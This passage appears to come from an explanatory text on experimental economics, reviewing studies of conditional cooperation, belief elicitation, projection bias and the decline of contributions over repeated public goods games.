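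| A computer, at random | The other members' average | Inequality aversion, residual factors | 0.440 | 52.9% |
| A computer, at random | The average of three unrelated random numbers | Residual factors | 0.322 | 40.8% |

The slope is the average increase in a student's contribution when the number rises by one. In the last version it should be zero, because the number is unrelated to anyone's contribution or earnings. Katuščák and Miklánek attribute the remaining slope to "residual factors", which they think are mainly confusion about the game and anchoring (letting an irrelevant number influence a decision).

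Subtracting each slope from the one above it gives an estimate of each motive's effect. Residual factors account for about 65 percent of the original slope, inequality aversion for 24 percent, conformity for 10 percent and reciprocity for less than 1 percent. These estimates assume that the motives' effects simply add up, and they depend on how some motives are classified. For instance, a person who responds to kindness from strangers by being kind to her own group would count as a conformist.

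Students who filled in four similar tables may not have noticed that the number was meaningless in one of them. Katuščák and Miklánek therefore recruited 120 more people, each of whom filled in only the first kind of table or the last. The instructions for the last kind explicitly said that the number was unconnected to the others' contributions, and a quiz tested whether people had understood. The slope was 0.475 for the first kind and 0.282 for the last, so the residual share was 59 percent. The share was 45 percent among people who answered every quiz question correctly, and 43 percent when calculated by counting conditional cooperators instead of comparing slopes.

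Katuščák and Miklánek conclude that residual factors cause at least 40 percent of conditional cooperation. That matches their lowest estimates, but the true share could be lower. The 45 percent figure comes from 48 people who filled in one table and 41 who filled in the other, and its standard error is 13 percentage points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 19 to 70 percent. Some participants may also have guessed that the experimenter wanted a rising response. Katuščák and Miklánek calculate that this could explain at most 22 percent of the slope in the random-number version.

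The result for reciprocity may depend on the high return. At 0.75, if the other three each give one more token, the student gains 2.25 tokens, but each of them also gains 1.25, so she may not think she owes them anything. At a return of 0.4, she would gain 1.2 and each of them only 0.2, so their contributions would look more like a favor. Still, Cappelletti, Güth and Ploner also found that reciprocity had little effect in a 2011 experiment with a more complicated payoff rule, while anchoring and inequality aversion mattered about equally.

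These shares describe an average slope and can't be used to infer the motive of any one person. Of the roughly 110 students who were conditional cooperators in the first version, about 66 also met the definition when responding to random numbers. The other 44 or so did not, so they are more likely to care what others give or earn.

### Changing the payoffs

A conditional cooperator who is averse to inequality should stop cooperating when defecting becomes profitable enough. For one who cooperates on principle, the gain from defecting should matter much less. Gächter, Lee and Sefton (2022) tested these predictions in *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, using a two-player game in which the second player responds to the first. They recruited 138 American online workers, of whom 106 finished. Each worker played eight games with different payoffs and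 learned no results until the end.

In each of the eight games, both players earned 500 points if both cooperated. In one game, a second mover who defected against a cooperator earned 600 points and left the first mover with 40, and 48 percent of participants cooperated conditionally. In another, the second mover earned 800 points by defecting and left the first mover with 180, and 27 percent cooperated conditionally. Across the games, people cooperated conditionally more often when defecting would hurt the first mover more, and less often when they had more to gain from it. Only 13 percent were conditional cooperators in all eight games, another 13 percent always defected, and the remaining 74 percent changed their strategy at least once.

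Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts this general pattern. If the second mover defects against a cooperator, she earns T and the first mover gets S. If both cooperate, each gets R. Defecting earns her T − R more than cooperating would, but puts her T − S ahead of the first mover, so she cooperates if β is greater than (T − R)/(T − S). The equivalent threshold in the public goods game is 1 − a. The table below shows what three people with different values of β would do if they expected the others to cooperate.

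| Game | β must exceed | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public goods game, return 0.4 | 0.60 | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |
| Public goods game, return 0.75 | 0.25 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Prisoner's dilemma, T = 600, S = 40 | 0.18 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Prisoner's dilemma, T = 800, S = 180 | 0.48 | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

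The players' choices were less orderly. The last game in the table has the highest threshold of the eight, so anyone who cooperates conditionally in that game should do so in all of them. But 27 percent cooperated conditionally in that game, and only 13 percent did so in all eight. People also change their strategies when the payoffs stay the same. Gächter and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Muller and colleagues in which participants stated their strategy for the same public goods game five times, and only 37 percent chose the same one every time. So differences in payoffs can't explain all of the switching by the 74 percent.

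Selfish people who make mistakes could produce a similar pattern, because they would usually defect but cooperate by mistake more often when doing so costs them little. In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022) tried to separate mistakes from concern for others. They first repeated the eight games with British students, 143 of whom finished. This time 19 percent always defected, 10 percent always cooperated conditionally and the rest switched. They then had 97 other students play 64 games as second movers, choosing only how to respond to a cooperative first mover.

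In 16 of these games, cooperating earned the second mover 100 points more than defecting, and about 97 percent of choices were cooperative. If people were selfish and only cooperated against their interest by mistake, cooperation should have been about as rare when defecting earned 100 points more as defection was in these 16 games, around 3 percent. It was much more common. This comparison ignores the students' expectations about the first mover, so Baader and colleagues also asked students for their expectations and estimated each student's β and tendency to make errors together. Among the 70 students with usable estimates, β averaged 0.41 and was significantly above zero for 64. A model with selfish preferences and errors fitted 80 percent of these students' choices, and adding concern for the other player raised that to 89 percent.

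They found little sign of reciprocity here too. A first mover who cooperates gives up a safe payoff, and a reciprocator should be more grateful the larger that payoff was. Only 4 of the 68 students they could test put significantly different weights on the first mover's earnings depending on what he had given up. At the 10 percent significance level they used, chance alone should produce about 7.

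An average β of 0.41 is too low to make someone contribute in a public goods game with a return of 0.4, where the threshold is 0.6. Two earlier studies that Baader and colleagues cite used sharing tasks and found averages of 0.47 and 0.48. If these values carry over to public goods games, inequality aversion alone would probably produce fewer conditional cooperators than the half or more that experiments usually find at that return. This fits Katuščák and Miklánek's finding that much conditional cooperation has other causes.

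Evidence from public goods games themselves is less clear. Thöni and Volk found similar shares of conditional cooperators across 17 studies with different returns and group sizes, which seems to contradict the idea that payoffs matter much. But they compared different groups of people, and their loose definition would still count people as conditional cooperators if they gave much less at a low return.

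### What the label can mean

Gächter took the early evidence to show that "there are types of players". In the 2024 published version of their study, Baader and colleagues instead describe conditional cooperation as "not a fixed trait", because it depends on both the game's incentives and the person's preferences. The two views can be reconciled. Some people care more than others about how their choices affect everyone else, and this can make them cooperate in several games. But whether they count as conditional cooperators in a particular game also depends on what cooperation costs there.

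A free-rider's all-zero table also doesn't show that she cares only about her own money. Suppose Nora's β is 0.55. If she had $10 and one other person had nothing, she would give him half. In a public goods game with a return of 0.4, she would still enter zero in every row of the table, because her β is below 0.6. At a return of 0.75, she would match the others if they all gave the same amount.

A rising schedule doesn't show that someone is kind or fair, since many people also produce one in response to random numbers. The schedule is better evidence of a social motive if it flattens when the numbers are meaningless, or if the person keeps cooperating when defecting becomes somewhat more profitable.

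Even so, the label can be informative about behavior outside the laboratory. In the Ethiopian forest groups that Rustagi and his colleagues studied, the share of conditional cooperators ranged from zero to 88 percent. *Conditional homo cooperativus* (2010), a news report on the research, describes many more young trees in forests whose groups had more conditional cooperators. Confusion alone would be a poor explanation for why rising schedules go with healthier forests. The study can't establish that conditional cooperators improved the forests, though, because seeing neighbors look after a forest well may also make people more willing to cooperate.

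## Whether expectations cause contributions

In an ordinary round, unlike in a contribution table, players have to guess what the others will give. Miles's contribution of zero is expectation-dependent defection only if he gave nothing because he expected the others to keep their tokens. He might instead have decided to keep his tokens for some other reason, and guessed that the others would keep theirs only when the experimenter asked.

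### Asking people what they expect

Experimenters usually measure beliefs by asking for them, and many pay a player more the closer her guess is to the others' actual average contribution. The payment rule affects which answer earns her the most. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that she thinks each of the other three has an 85 percent chance of giving all 20 tokens and a 15 percent chance of giving none. If they choose independently, their average has an expected value of 17 but a 61 percent chance of being exactly 20.

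One rule pays a fixed prize minus the square of her error. If she reports r, her expected deduction is the variance of the others' average plus (r − 17)², so she does best by reporting 17. If the experimenter instead deducts the absolute error, or pays only for an exact guess, she does best by reporting 20. Two experimenters using different rules could therefore record different beliefs for the same person.

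Paying for accurate guesses can also give a cautious player a reason to misreport what she expects. If she has contributed a lot, she loses money when the others give little. She can insure herself by reporting a low guess, which earns her the accuracy bonus in that case. A small bonus limits the problem because it offsets little of the loss.

*The effects of (incentivized) belief elicitation in public goods experiments* (Gächter and Renner, 2010) compared repeated games in which players were paid for accurate guesses about others' contributions, guessed without pay, or made no guesses. Players guessed significantly more accurately when they were paid for accuracy, and their contributions rose slightly more steeply with what they expected others to contribute. There is less reason to pay for guesses in other kinds of experiment, where unpaid answers seem to do about as well as answers under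 rather complex payment schemes. The two findings are compatible if a simple bonus makes people think harder and a complicated one confuses them.

### Whether the question changes behavior

Asking players to guess what others will contribute may change what they contribute themselves. Croson (2000), in *Thinking like a game theorist*, found that players contributed less when she asked for their beliefs. One possible reason is that thinking about others' choices leads players to analyse the game and notice that they always earn more by giving nothing. But Wilcox and Feltovich, in a comment also called *Thinking Like a Game Theorist*, reported a similar experiment in which the question did not lower contributions. They found that none of the small differences between the two experiments satisfactorily explained the different results. Gächter and Renner found that contributions tended to be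 higher when players made paid guesses than when they made unpaid guesses or none.

It's unclear why these results differ. Thinking about the others might remind conditional cooperators to match them and remind selfish players that they needn't, in which case the overall effect would depend on how many of each type are playing. If a researcher compares two treatments that both include the question, any effect it has on contributions may be similar in both. The question is a bigger problem when only one of them includes it.

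### Why the correlation can mislead

People who expect more from others usually give more themselves. Their expectations may cause their contributions, but projection, the assumption that other people are somewhat like oneself, can produce the same pattern. Suppose half the players always give 20 tokens and the other half always give none. Because of projection, the givers expect an average contribution of 15 tokens and the others expect 5. Contributions then rise by two tokens for every extra token that a player expects, even though no player would change her contribution if she learned the true average.

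Such projection is the false consensus effect mentioned earlier, which Lee Ross and his colleagues described in 1977. It can be rational. Suppose that, before considering her own inclination, a player thinks every share of contributors from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. Her inclination is her only evidence about the actual share. By Bayes' rule, she should expect two thirds of the others to contribute if she is inclined to contribute herself, and one third if she isn't.

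Harold Kelley and Anthony Stahelski had already offered a different explanation in 1970, tracing the beliefs of cooperators and competitors to their dealings with other people. If a competitive person provokes competition in others, she will see little cooperation and come to expect little. Her expectation may then accurately reflect her experience, though her own behavior helped produce that experience. People may also adopt low expectations because these give them an excuse to keep their tokens.

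Two equations show how much projection can distort an estimate. Let g be a player's contribution and b her belief:

g = k + m × b + u

b = c + p × g + v

Here k and c are constants, m is the effect of beliefs on contributions, and p is the effect of a player's own contribution on her belief. The term u covers everything else that makes her more or less generous, and v covers everything else that affects her expectation, such as what she saw in an earlier game. If u and v are independent and vary equally, an ordinary regression of contributions on beliefs gives a slope of

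(m + p) / (1 + p²).

If m is 0.3 and p is 0.5, the regression gives 0.64, more than twice the true effect of beliefs. If beliefs had no effect, it would still give 0.4. An ordinary regression can also make the effect look too small, because careless answers add random errors to reported beliefs, which flatten the slope.

Smith (2015), in *Modeling the dynamics of contributions and beliefs in repeated public good games*, used a system of simultaneous equations to estimate how beliefs affect contributions and how contributions affect beliefs. He calls the second effect "projection bias". The working paper *On the Dynamics of Contributions and Beliefs in Repeated Public Good Games* examines timing with a Granger causality test, which checks whether past values of one series improve predictions of another series made from its own past values. Contributions and beliefs declined together, and neither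 led the other. This doesn't rule out causation in either direction, because players form a belief and choose a contribution in the same round, and the test can miss an effect that occurs within a round.

### Changing beliefs from outside

To separate m from p, a researcher needs something that changes beliefs and affects contributions in no other way, which economists call an instrumental variable. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin for each player. If it lands heads, he tells her about an earlier group that gave an average of 12 tokens, and if it lands tails, about one that gave 4. The players who hear about the more generous group then expect others to give 4 tokens more than the remaining players do, and contribute 1.2 tokens more themselves. Each extra token a player expects from others therefore raises her own contribution by 1.2/4 = 0.3 tokens. Projection doesn't distort this estimate,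 because the coin toss has nothing to do with how generous anyone is.

In repeated public goods games, instrumental-variable estimates of the effect of beliefs on contributions are about half as large as estimates from ordinary regression. This suggests that expectations cause contributions, but that a good part of the correlation between the two has another source. Beliefs still seem to matter a great deal, since a model that uses only their causal effect predicts contributions well compared with models in which players respond directly to what others gave in the previous round.

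This gap does not appear in every experiment. In one, participants learned the mean and standard deviation of earlier players' contributions, and the researchers used these figures as instruments for beliefs. They found no evidence that beliefs were endogenous, through either projection or a shared cause behind beliefs and contributions, whether people decided once or repeatedly. But instrumental estimates are usually much less precise than ordinary ones, so the test could have missed a moderate amount of projection.

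The method is also valid only if the information affects contributions through beliefs alone, which is doubtful. A player who hears that an earlier group gave 12 tokens may conform to that figure, whatever she expects her own group to do. She may also anchor on it, as many of Katuščák and Miklánek's students may have done with random numbers. The slope in that experiment was 0.32, so if information about real players causes similar anchoring, an instrumental estimate of 0.3 could be largely due to it.

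Costa-Gomes, Huck and Weizsäcker (2010), in *Beliefs and Actions in the Trust Game*, created instrumental variables to estimate the effect of beliefs in a different game. A sender in a trust game can profit if the recipient returns enough, so even a selfish sender should send more when she expects more back. A selfish player in a public goods game has no such reason to give more when she expects others to give more. Evidence that beliefs cause trust therefore shows that people act on their expectations, but not that they care about matching what others give.

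### Telling Zurich students what others gave

Students at the University of Zurich decided anonymously each semester whether to give 7 Swiss francs (about $4.20) to a fund for students in financial difficulty and 5 francs (about $3) to a fund for foreign students. Frey and Meier (2004), in *Social Comparisons and Pro-social Behavior*, used this choice for a field experiment. The university told 1,000 randomly selected students that 64 percent of students had contributed to the two funds in the past, and told another 1,000 that 46 percent had. Both figures were true, since the first came from a recent semester and the second was a ten-year average.

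Frey and Meier also asked a separate group of 500 students to guess how many others gave, and paid them for accurate guesses. Of the 431 who re-enrolled, 258 answered. On average, they guessed that 57 percent gave, but 67 percent did, so they were too pessimistic, unlike the participants in Fischbacher and Gächter's laboratory. Students who expected more others to give were more likely to give, with a correlation of 0.34.

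With this design, researchers can directly compare the effect of information with the relationship the correlation would suggest. Each row below compares 64 percent with 46 percent.

| Difference between the students | Adjusted for past giving | Increase in the probability of giving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the university told them | No | 2.3 points |
| What the university told them | Yes | 4.6 points |
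| What they said they expected | No | 11.5 points |
| What they said they expected | Yes | 5.3 points |

The correlation alone would suggest an effect of 11.5 percentage points, two and a half times the adjusted effect of the information. Frey and Meier attribute the gap to false consensus. How much a student likes to give may also influence what she expects of others. Her past giving reflects that preference, so adjusting for it removes part of the false consensus and lowers the estimate based on expectations to 5.3 points, close to the effect of the information.

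The agreement between 4.6 and 5.3 is less impressive than it looks because the estimates are imprecise. Without adjustment, 77.0 percent of students gave after hearing the high figure and 74.7 percent after hearing the low one. This difference of 2.3 points isn't statistically significant, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −1.5 to 6.1 points. Frey and Meier mark the adjusted estimate as significant at the 1 percent level, but the z-value they report, 2.20, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03, which is significant only at the 5 percent level. Random selection should have made the two groups similar, so the increase from 2.3 to 4.6 points after adjustment suggests that they differed by chance in past giving, and the adjusted figure is therefore probably better.

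The 4.6-point effect of an 18-point difference in the reported rate works out to about 0.26 points per point. In contribution tables, people typically give about half a token more for each extra token the others give. The field effect looks roughly half as strong, though a yes-or-no donation is hard to compare with a choice among 21 amounts. The information may also have changed beliefs by less than 18 points, since some students would have doubted it or barely read it. If beliefs moved by only 9 points, the effect per point of belief would be about 0.5. Frey and Meier measured expectations in a separate group, so their data can't show how far the information moved beliefs.

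Anchoring is a less likely explanation here than in the laboratory. Students could only give the fixed amount or nothing, so a number like 64 could not pull their donations toward it. But information about other donors can suggest that the charity is worth supporting, which it can't do in a game with known payoffs. Frey and Meier mention this possibility along with fairness and conformity, and say that their results can't distinguish between them. It may also help explain a much larger effect they cite from a university fundraising campaign. John List and David Lucking-Reiley found that donations increased sixfold when the money already available rose from 10 to 67 percent. Donors there might reasonably have thought the campaign was more likely to succeed.

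Students who heard the low figure, that only 46 percent gave, donated slightly more often than those who received no information, of whom 72.9 percent donated. Once Frey and Meier accounted for lasting differences between students, they found no significant effect of the low figure in either direction. The high figure did increase giving relative to no information. The average student probably expected about 57 percent to give, so the low figure was only mildly bad news. Students who learned that almost nobody gave might have reacted quite differently.

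### Evidence from general populations

Students may respond to information about others more or less than other adults do. Bechtel and Scheve (2017), in *Who Cooperates?*, ran a public goods game in representative surveys of 8,500 people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, and experimentally varied how much cooperation people expected from others. Each person saw only one version, so the purpose was harder to guess than with a contribution table, where the 21 rows make it fairly obvious that the experimenter is interested in how people respond to others.

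Higher expected cooperation caused a statistically significant increase in contributions. This is better evidence than any correlation that expectations matter in the general population. It is weaker evidence of how much they matter, because a sample of this size can detect very small effects. If the 8,500 people were split evenly between two versions, and contributions had a standard deviation of 30 percent of the endowment, a difference of about 1.3 percent of the endowment would be significant. Bechtel and Scheve also classified people's contribution schedules and found that almost half were conditionally cooperative, about the same share as in the original Zurich experiment. The conditional cooperators were richer, younger and more educated on average.

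Changing what people expect of others can also change what they think others expect of them. Dufwenberg, Gächter and Hennig-Schmidt (2006), in *The Framing of Games and the Psychology of Strategic Choice*, described one-shot public goods games to participants in four different ways. The descriptions affected contributions, first-order beliefs (what a player thinks the others will give) and second-order beliefs (what she thinks they expect from her). Someone who dislikes letting people down may give more because of her second-order belief, a motive that Dufwenberg and colleagues call guilt aversion. Similarly, a student who hears that 64 percent of her peers donated might feel that they expect her to donate. Her donation would then be an effect of the information, but it wouldn't show that she gives because she expects others to give.

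### When expectations don't move

Raising the marginal per capita return might also raise expectations, since each player can see that contributing now costs everyone less. Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2024), in *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, tested this by doubling the return from 0.4 to 0.8 in groups of four who played a single round. This reduced the cost of giving a token from 0.6 to 0.2 and doubled what the group received from it. The main comparison involved 716 people, including students in Austria and members of the British public.

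Neither contributions nor expectations changed noticeably. With the endowment held at 100 units, average contributions were 0.7 percentage points lower at the higher return (95 percent confidence interval −6.4 to 5.0), and expectations were 1.2 points lower (−5.7 to 3.2). In a third version, Struwe and colleagues also halved the endowment, so that full cooperation earned the same as at the lower return. Contributions were then 4.7 points higher, but this difference wasn't significant either. People gave 40 to 50 percent of their endowments in all versions, so unusually uncooperative participants don't explain the result. A larger and more complicated experiment, in which some people benefited from the project but couldn't contribute to it, also showed no response to the return.

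This is surprising, because earlier experiments with repeated games typically found first-round increases of 17 to 30 points for comparably large changes in the return. Struwe and colleagues suggest that people who know they will play again may think ahead or plan to reciprocate. Neither is possible in a one-shot game. The result is also hard to reconcile with inequality aversion, since the threshold that β must exceed falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and more people should be willing to match others. But a fair-minded player who fears earning less than free-riders might still hold back at both returns, and the new payoffs did not make people less likely to expect free-riding.

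We can't tell from this result whether expectations affect contributions, because expectations barely changed. Even if they had risen, the experiment would not have isolated their effect, because a higher return also gives people other reasons to contribute. Two one-shot prisoner's dilemma experiments that Struwe and colleagues cite have the same problem. In both, cooperation and expectations rose with the benefits of cooperating. People may have cooperated because they expected others to, or the better payoffs may have increased both cooperation and expectations.

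### Who responds

Individual responses can differ greatly from the average effect. In Zurich, more than half of the students in the experiment had given on every previous occasion, and about 10 percent had never given. Frey and Meier found that both groups responded little to the information, while students who had only sometimes given responded most. Students who had always given could not respond to the high figure by giving more often. But those who had never given could have started, and learning that 64 percent of others gave had little effect on them. Some were probably selfish free-riders. Others may have disliked these particular funds, or may have needed to hear that nearly everyone gave.

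An average effect of 0.3 tokens for each token expected from others could mean that everyone gives 30 percent of what they expect. It could also mean that 30 percent of people match their expectations, as Miles does, and 70 percent give nothing whatever they expect, as Nora does. Both populations would give nothing if everyone expected zero. If everyone came to expect 20 tokens, each person in the first population would give 6, while in the second, 30 percent would give all 20 and the rest would still give nothing.

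## Why contributions fall over repeated rounds

Expectations and contributions usually fall together over repeated rounds. Fischbacher and Gächter measured schedules, expectations and contributions in the same people. They found that the decline starts with the schedules, rather than with hopeful people becoming pessimistic when they see how little others give. Most people want to give somewhat less than they expect from others, so the average contribution falls, and expectations then fall too.

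### A contribution table and ten rounds

The 140 participants, all students in Zurich, took part in two experiments with the payoffs described earlier. In one, they filled in a contribution table for a game they played once. In the other, they played ten ordinary rounds in groups that changed after every round. In each round they also guessed the average contribution of the other three members, and earned 3 points for an exact guess, 2 for being off by one token and 1 for being off by two.

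Three sessions began with the table and three with the ten rounds, and participants didn't know about the second experiment until the first was over. The people who filled in the table after the ten rounds gave schedules very similar to those of the people who filled it in first. If ten disappointing rounds had made people less willing to match others, the later schedules should have had lower numbers. Fourteen people entered zero in every row when the table came first, and 18 did when it came last.

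Under the 2001 rule, 55 percent of participants were conditional cooperators, 23 percent were free-riders, 12 percent had hump-shaped schedules, and 10 percent fitted none of these types.

A participant's contribution can be predicted from her table by finding the amount she entered beside the average she expects others to give. These predictions were useful but far from exact. People with steeper tables tended to respond more strongly to their own beliefs about others' contributions during the ten rounds, with a correlation of 0.39. But only 14 percent of participants gave nothing throughout the ten rounds, so at least 12 of the 32 who had entered zero in every row contributed at some point.

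### How people revise their expectations

Fischbacher and Gächter estimated how a player's belief depends on what she believed before and what she has just seen:

belief = 0.415 × others' contribution last round + 0.569 × own belief last round + 0.118.

Someone who expected the others to give 10 tokens and then saw them give 4 would expect about 7.5 in the next round, so her belief would move less than halfway towards what she saw. If she expected 8 and the others gave 8, her belief would hardly change, because the weights on her earlier belief and on what she saw add up to 0.984.

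The equation for people's expectations was much the same in rounds 2 to 5 as in rounds 6 to 10, and adding the round number did not significantly improve it. People came to expect less of others because they had seen low contributions, and there is little sign that the approaching end of the game also lowered their expectations.

### How much they gave at a given expectation

A second equation describes contributions:

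contribution = 0.242 × predicted contribution + 0.666 × belief − 0.473.

If people had followed their tables exactly, the predicted contribution would have a weight of 1 and the belief a weight of 0. Excluding the 10 percent of participants whose schedules fitted none of the types makes the weights more even, at 0.443 and 0.545. With these weights, a participant who expects others to give 8 tokens, and whose table entry for 8 is 4, would give about 5.8. On average, people gave an amount between their table entry and an exact match, so they were more cooperative in the ten rounds than their tables implied.

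Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that some participants gave extra to encourage generosity among everyone they might meet. Projection may also explain some of the weight on beliefs.

Contributions fell by about 0.64 tokens per round. Controlling for beliefs and predicted contributions reduced the fall to 0.06 tokens per round, which is not significantly different from zero. An explanation of the decline therefore has to involve what people expected others to contribute, how they responded to those expectations, or both.

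### Six simulations

Fischbacher and Gächter simulated the ten rounds with different assumptions about the players to separate these possibilities. The simulations used the participants' actual first-round beliefs and contributions and the actual sequence of groups. In half of the simulations, players updated their beliefs by the estimated equation. In the other half, players had "naive" beliefs and expected exactly what their group-mates had given in the previous round.

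| How players contribute | Naive beliefs | Estimated updating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone matches her belief exactly | Stays at about 8 tokens | Stays at about 8 tokens |
| Each player uses her own schedule | Falls much faster than in the experiment | Falls about as fast as in the experiment |
| Everyone uses the average schedule | Close to the version with individual schedules | Close to the version with individual schedules, but levels off near the end |

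Exact matchers keep contributing with either kind of belief. If they all give 8 tokens, they see 8, expect about 8 and give about 8 again. Taken literally, a combined weight of 0.984 could reduce contributions by at most 14 percent over nine rounds. The constant of 0.118 offsets most of that reduction, so contributions would fall only from 8 to about 7.9.

When players instead use the schedules that people wrote down, contributions fall. Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that players come to expect less of others because contributions fall, and that the desire to give less than others starts the process. The decline still depends on changing beliefs, because a player who never revised her expectation would have no reason to contribute less from one round to the next.

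The simulation with individual schedules and estimated updating fits the data very closely. A regression of actual on simulated contributions has a slope of 1.002, where 1 would be ideal. This fit is weaker evidence because the simulation uses equations that Fischbacher and Gächter estimated from the same ten rounds. Comparing exact matching with real schedules is more informative, since it shows which assumption produces the decline.

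### A worked example with identical players

The average schedule in the experiment was

contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × belief.

Suppose everyone gives 8 tokens, the actual average, in the first round and follows this schedule from the second round on. For the version with estimated updating, suppose they also expected others to give 8 in the first round.

| Round | Contribution, naive beliefs | Belief, estimated updating | Contribution, estimated updating |
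| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 2.1 |

In round two, everyone still expects 8 tokens, but under the schedule they give only 4.4. They see this and expect less in round three, so they give less again. Naive players adjust their expectations fully to the last round's contributions, so they reach low contributions sooner. Players who update gradually still expect 5.3 tokens in round four, so they contribute more.

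With naive beliefs, contributions fall until they reach about 1.7 tokens, where people following the average schedule give exactly what they expect others to give. Above that point, everyone gives less than they expect from others, so the average falls. If people always matched what they expected others to give, contributions could stay at any level.

The example exaggerates the first drop because real participants gave more than their tables implied. The second equation allows for this. If identical players follow it, with the average schedule as their predicted contribution, they give about 5.9 tokens in round two, 4.6 in round four and 2.2 in round ten, which is closer to the steady decline in the experiment.

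Fischbacher and Gächter write in their abstract that "universal free riding thus eventually emerges", but ten rounds weren't enough to show this. By their fitted trend, people still gave about 2 tokens on average in the last round.

### Whether the decline needs free-riders

Contributions fall in the worked example even though nobody in it is selfish. But the average schedule is flatter because it includes the 23 percent of participants who entered zero in every row. Without them, it would be roughly 1.24 + 0.55 × belief. If everyone followed that schedule with naive beliefs, contributions would fall from 8 tokens to 5.6, 4.4 and 3.6, and level off at about 2.8. So imperfect matching by people who aren't free-riders would still remove about two thirds of the initial contributions.

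Free-riders could also cause a decline even if everyone else matched exactly, but none of the six simulations covers this case. Suppose 23 percent of players, like Nora, give nothing and the rest, like Miles, match exactly what they saw in the previous round. On average, the others in a matcher's group give only 77 percent of what the matchers give, so the matchers' contributions would fall from 8 tokens to about 6.2, 4.8 and 3.7 over the next three rounds. The simulations show that contributions can fall without free-riders, but not that free-riders would do little harm in a population of exact matchers.

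Conditional cooperators also begin with different expectations, but these differences wouldn't by themselves lower average contributions if everyone gave exactly what they expected others to give and updated their expectations according to the estimated equation. Optimists would reduce their contributions by about as much as pessimists raised theirs. For the differences to cause a decline, optimists would have to respond more strongly to lower-than-expected contributions than pessimists did to higher-than-expected ones.

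### Why expectations stay too high

Imperfect matching helps explain why average beliefs stayed above average contributions in almost every round. In the worked example, players who update their beliefs as estimated expect 5.3 tokens by round four and give 3.2. Each intends to give less than the others but doesn't realise that the others intend the same. After every round they see that contributions were lower than they expected, but they keep part of their old belief, so they expect too much again in the next round.

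The payment rule for guesses probably doesn't explain the gap. It rewarded participants for naming a likely value, even if it wasn't the mean. When most people give little and a few give a lot, the most likely group average tends to be lower than the mean, so the rule should if anything have lowered the reported beliefs. But guesses can't go below zero, so when contributions are close to zero, most wrong guesses will be too high. That may explain some of the optimism in the last rounds, but not the earlier gap.

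This optimism slowed the decline. If participants had known what their group-mates were about to give, most would have expected less, and the conditional cooperators among them would have given less.

### Playing without feedback

If people reduce their contributions because of what they see others give, contributions should not fall when people can't see what others give. Neugebauer, Perote and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Selfish-biased conditional cooperation* with 36 people at the University of Bari. Participants played ten rounds in fixed groups of three, with a marginal per capita return of 0.5, and earned money for accurate guesses about their partners' contributions. Half learned their partners' total contribution and their own earnings after each round, while the other half learned nothing until the end.

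| | With feedback | Without feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contribution in round one | 35.2% | 39.2% |
| Average contribution over ten rounds | 24.4% | 41.4% |
| Expected contribution in round one | 43.3% | 47.3% |
| Average expected contribution over ten rounds | 32.6% | 51.0% |

When people got feedback on others' contributions, both their contributions and their expectations fell. Without feedback, neither showed a significant trend, although people still gave less than they expected from others, by about 10% of the endowment. This gap evidently doesn't make contributions fall until people find out that others also give less than they expect from others. Just thinking about the game ten times didn't make them more pessimistic either.

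The experiment is small, with six groups in the version with feedback. The difference between the two versions has a p-value of 0.045 for average contributions and 0.096 for expectations. The feedback also included players' earnings, so they could learn from their payoffs as well as from each other.

Neugebauer and colleagues found no significant trend in the correlation between contributions and expectations over the course of the game, in either version. With feedback, players also overestimated their partners' contributions by about as much at the end of the game as at the start. Both results fit Fischbacher and Gächter's account, in which people keep the same contribution schedules but give less as they come to expect less from others.

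Individual players can be harder to interpret. One participant who received feedback expected her partners to give everything in round one, and gave everything herself. In round two she expected half and gave half. From round three to round nine she expected between 19 and 25 percent and gave nothing. She may have had a fixed schedule all along, matching her partners exactly when they gave a lot and giving nothing when they gave little. Or she may have been willing to match 25 percent at the start and stopped being willing after two disappointments. Her choices and stated beliefs fit both explanations, and researchers could distinguish them only by having her fill in a new contribution table in each round.

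### When the schedules themselves change

In *The stability of conditional cooperation*, Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020) asked people for a new contribution table in every round. Their 134 participants at the University of Trento played a two-player game in which each player has 100 tokens and can transfer 0, 50 or 100 to the other, who receives three times that amount. One player moves first and the other responds. Before learning their roles, participants chose a first move and a response to each of the three possible first moves, and these responses made up the table. They met a randomly chosen partner in each of the ten rounds and also stated what they expected that partner to do.

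About two thirds of the participants were conditional cooperators in the first round. Many of them later switched to transferring nothing, regardless of what the first mover did, while hardly anyone switched the other way. Andreozzi and colleagues counted a participant as stable if her first-round type was also the type she chose most often in the last five rounds.

| Type in the first round | Stable | Changed |
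| --- | --- | --- |
| Transfers nothing in every case | 27 (77%) | 8 |
| Matches exactly | 16 (30%) | 38 |
| Gives more when the other does, without matching exactly | 16 (48%) | 17 |

The people who began by matching exactly, like Miles, were the least likely of these three groups to stay the same. If Miles becomes a free-rider, his first-round table would still show him as a conditional cooperator, but by round ten he would give nothing even if he knew that the other player had transferred everything. His zero contribution would no longer be expectation-dependent defection, although it might have been a few rounds earlier.

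Falling expectations don't account for all of this change. After adjusting for beliefs, the odds that a participant chose a conditionally cooperative strategy still fell by about 16 percent per round, or almost 80 percent over nine rounds. People who expected others to reward a full transfer were more likely to be conditional cooperators themselves, though this may partly be because they projected their own strategy onto others.

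Andreozzi and colleagues consider three explanations. Conditional cooperators may have stopped reciprocating once they learned that many people would exploit them, even if their current partner had been generous. Selfish players may have needed time to notice that reciprocating costs them money. Or people may have cooperated early to influence a pool of partners they could meet again, then stopped near the end.

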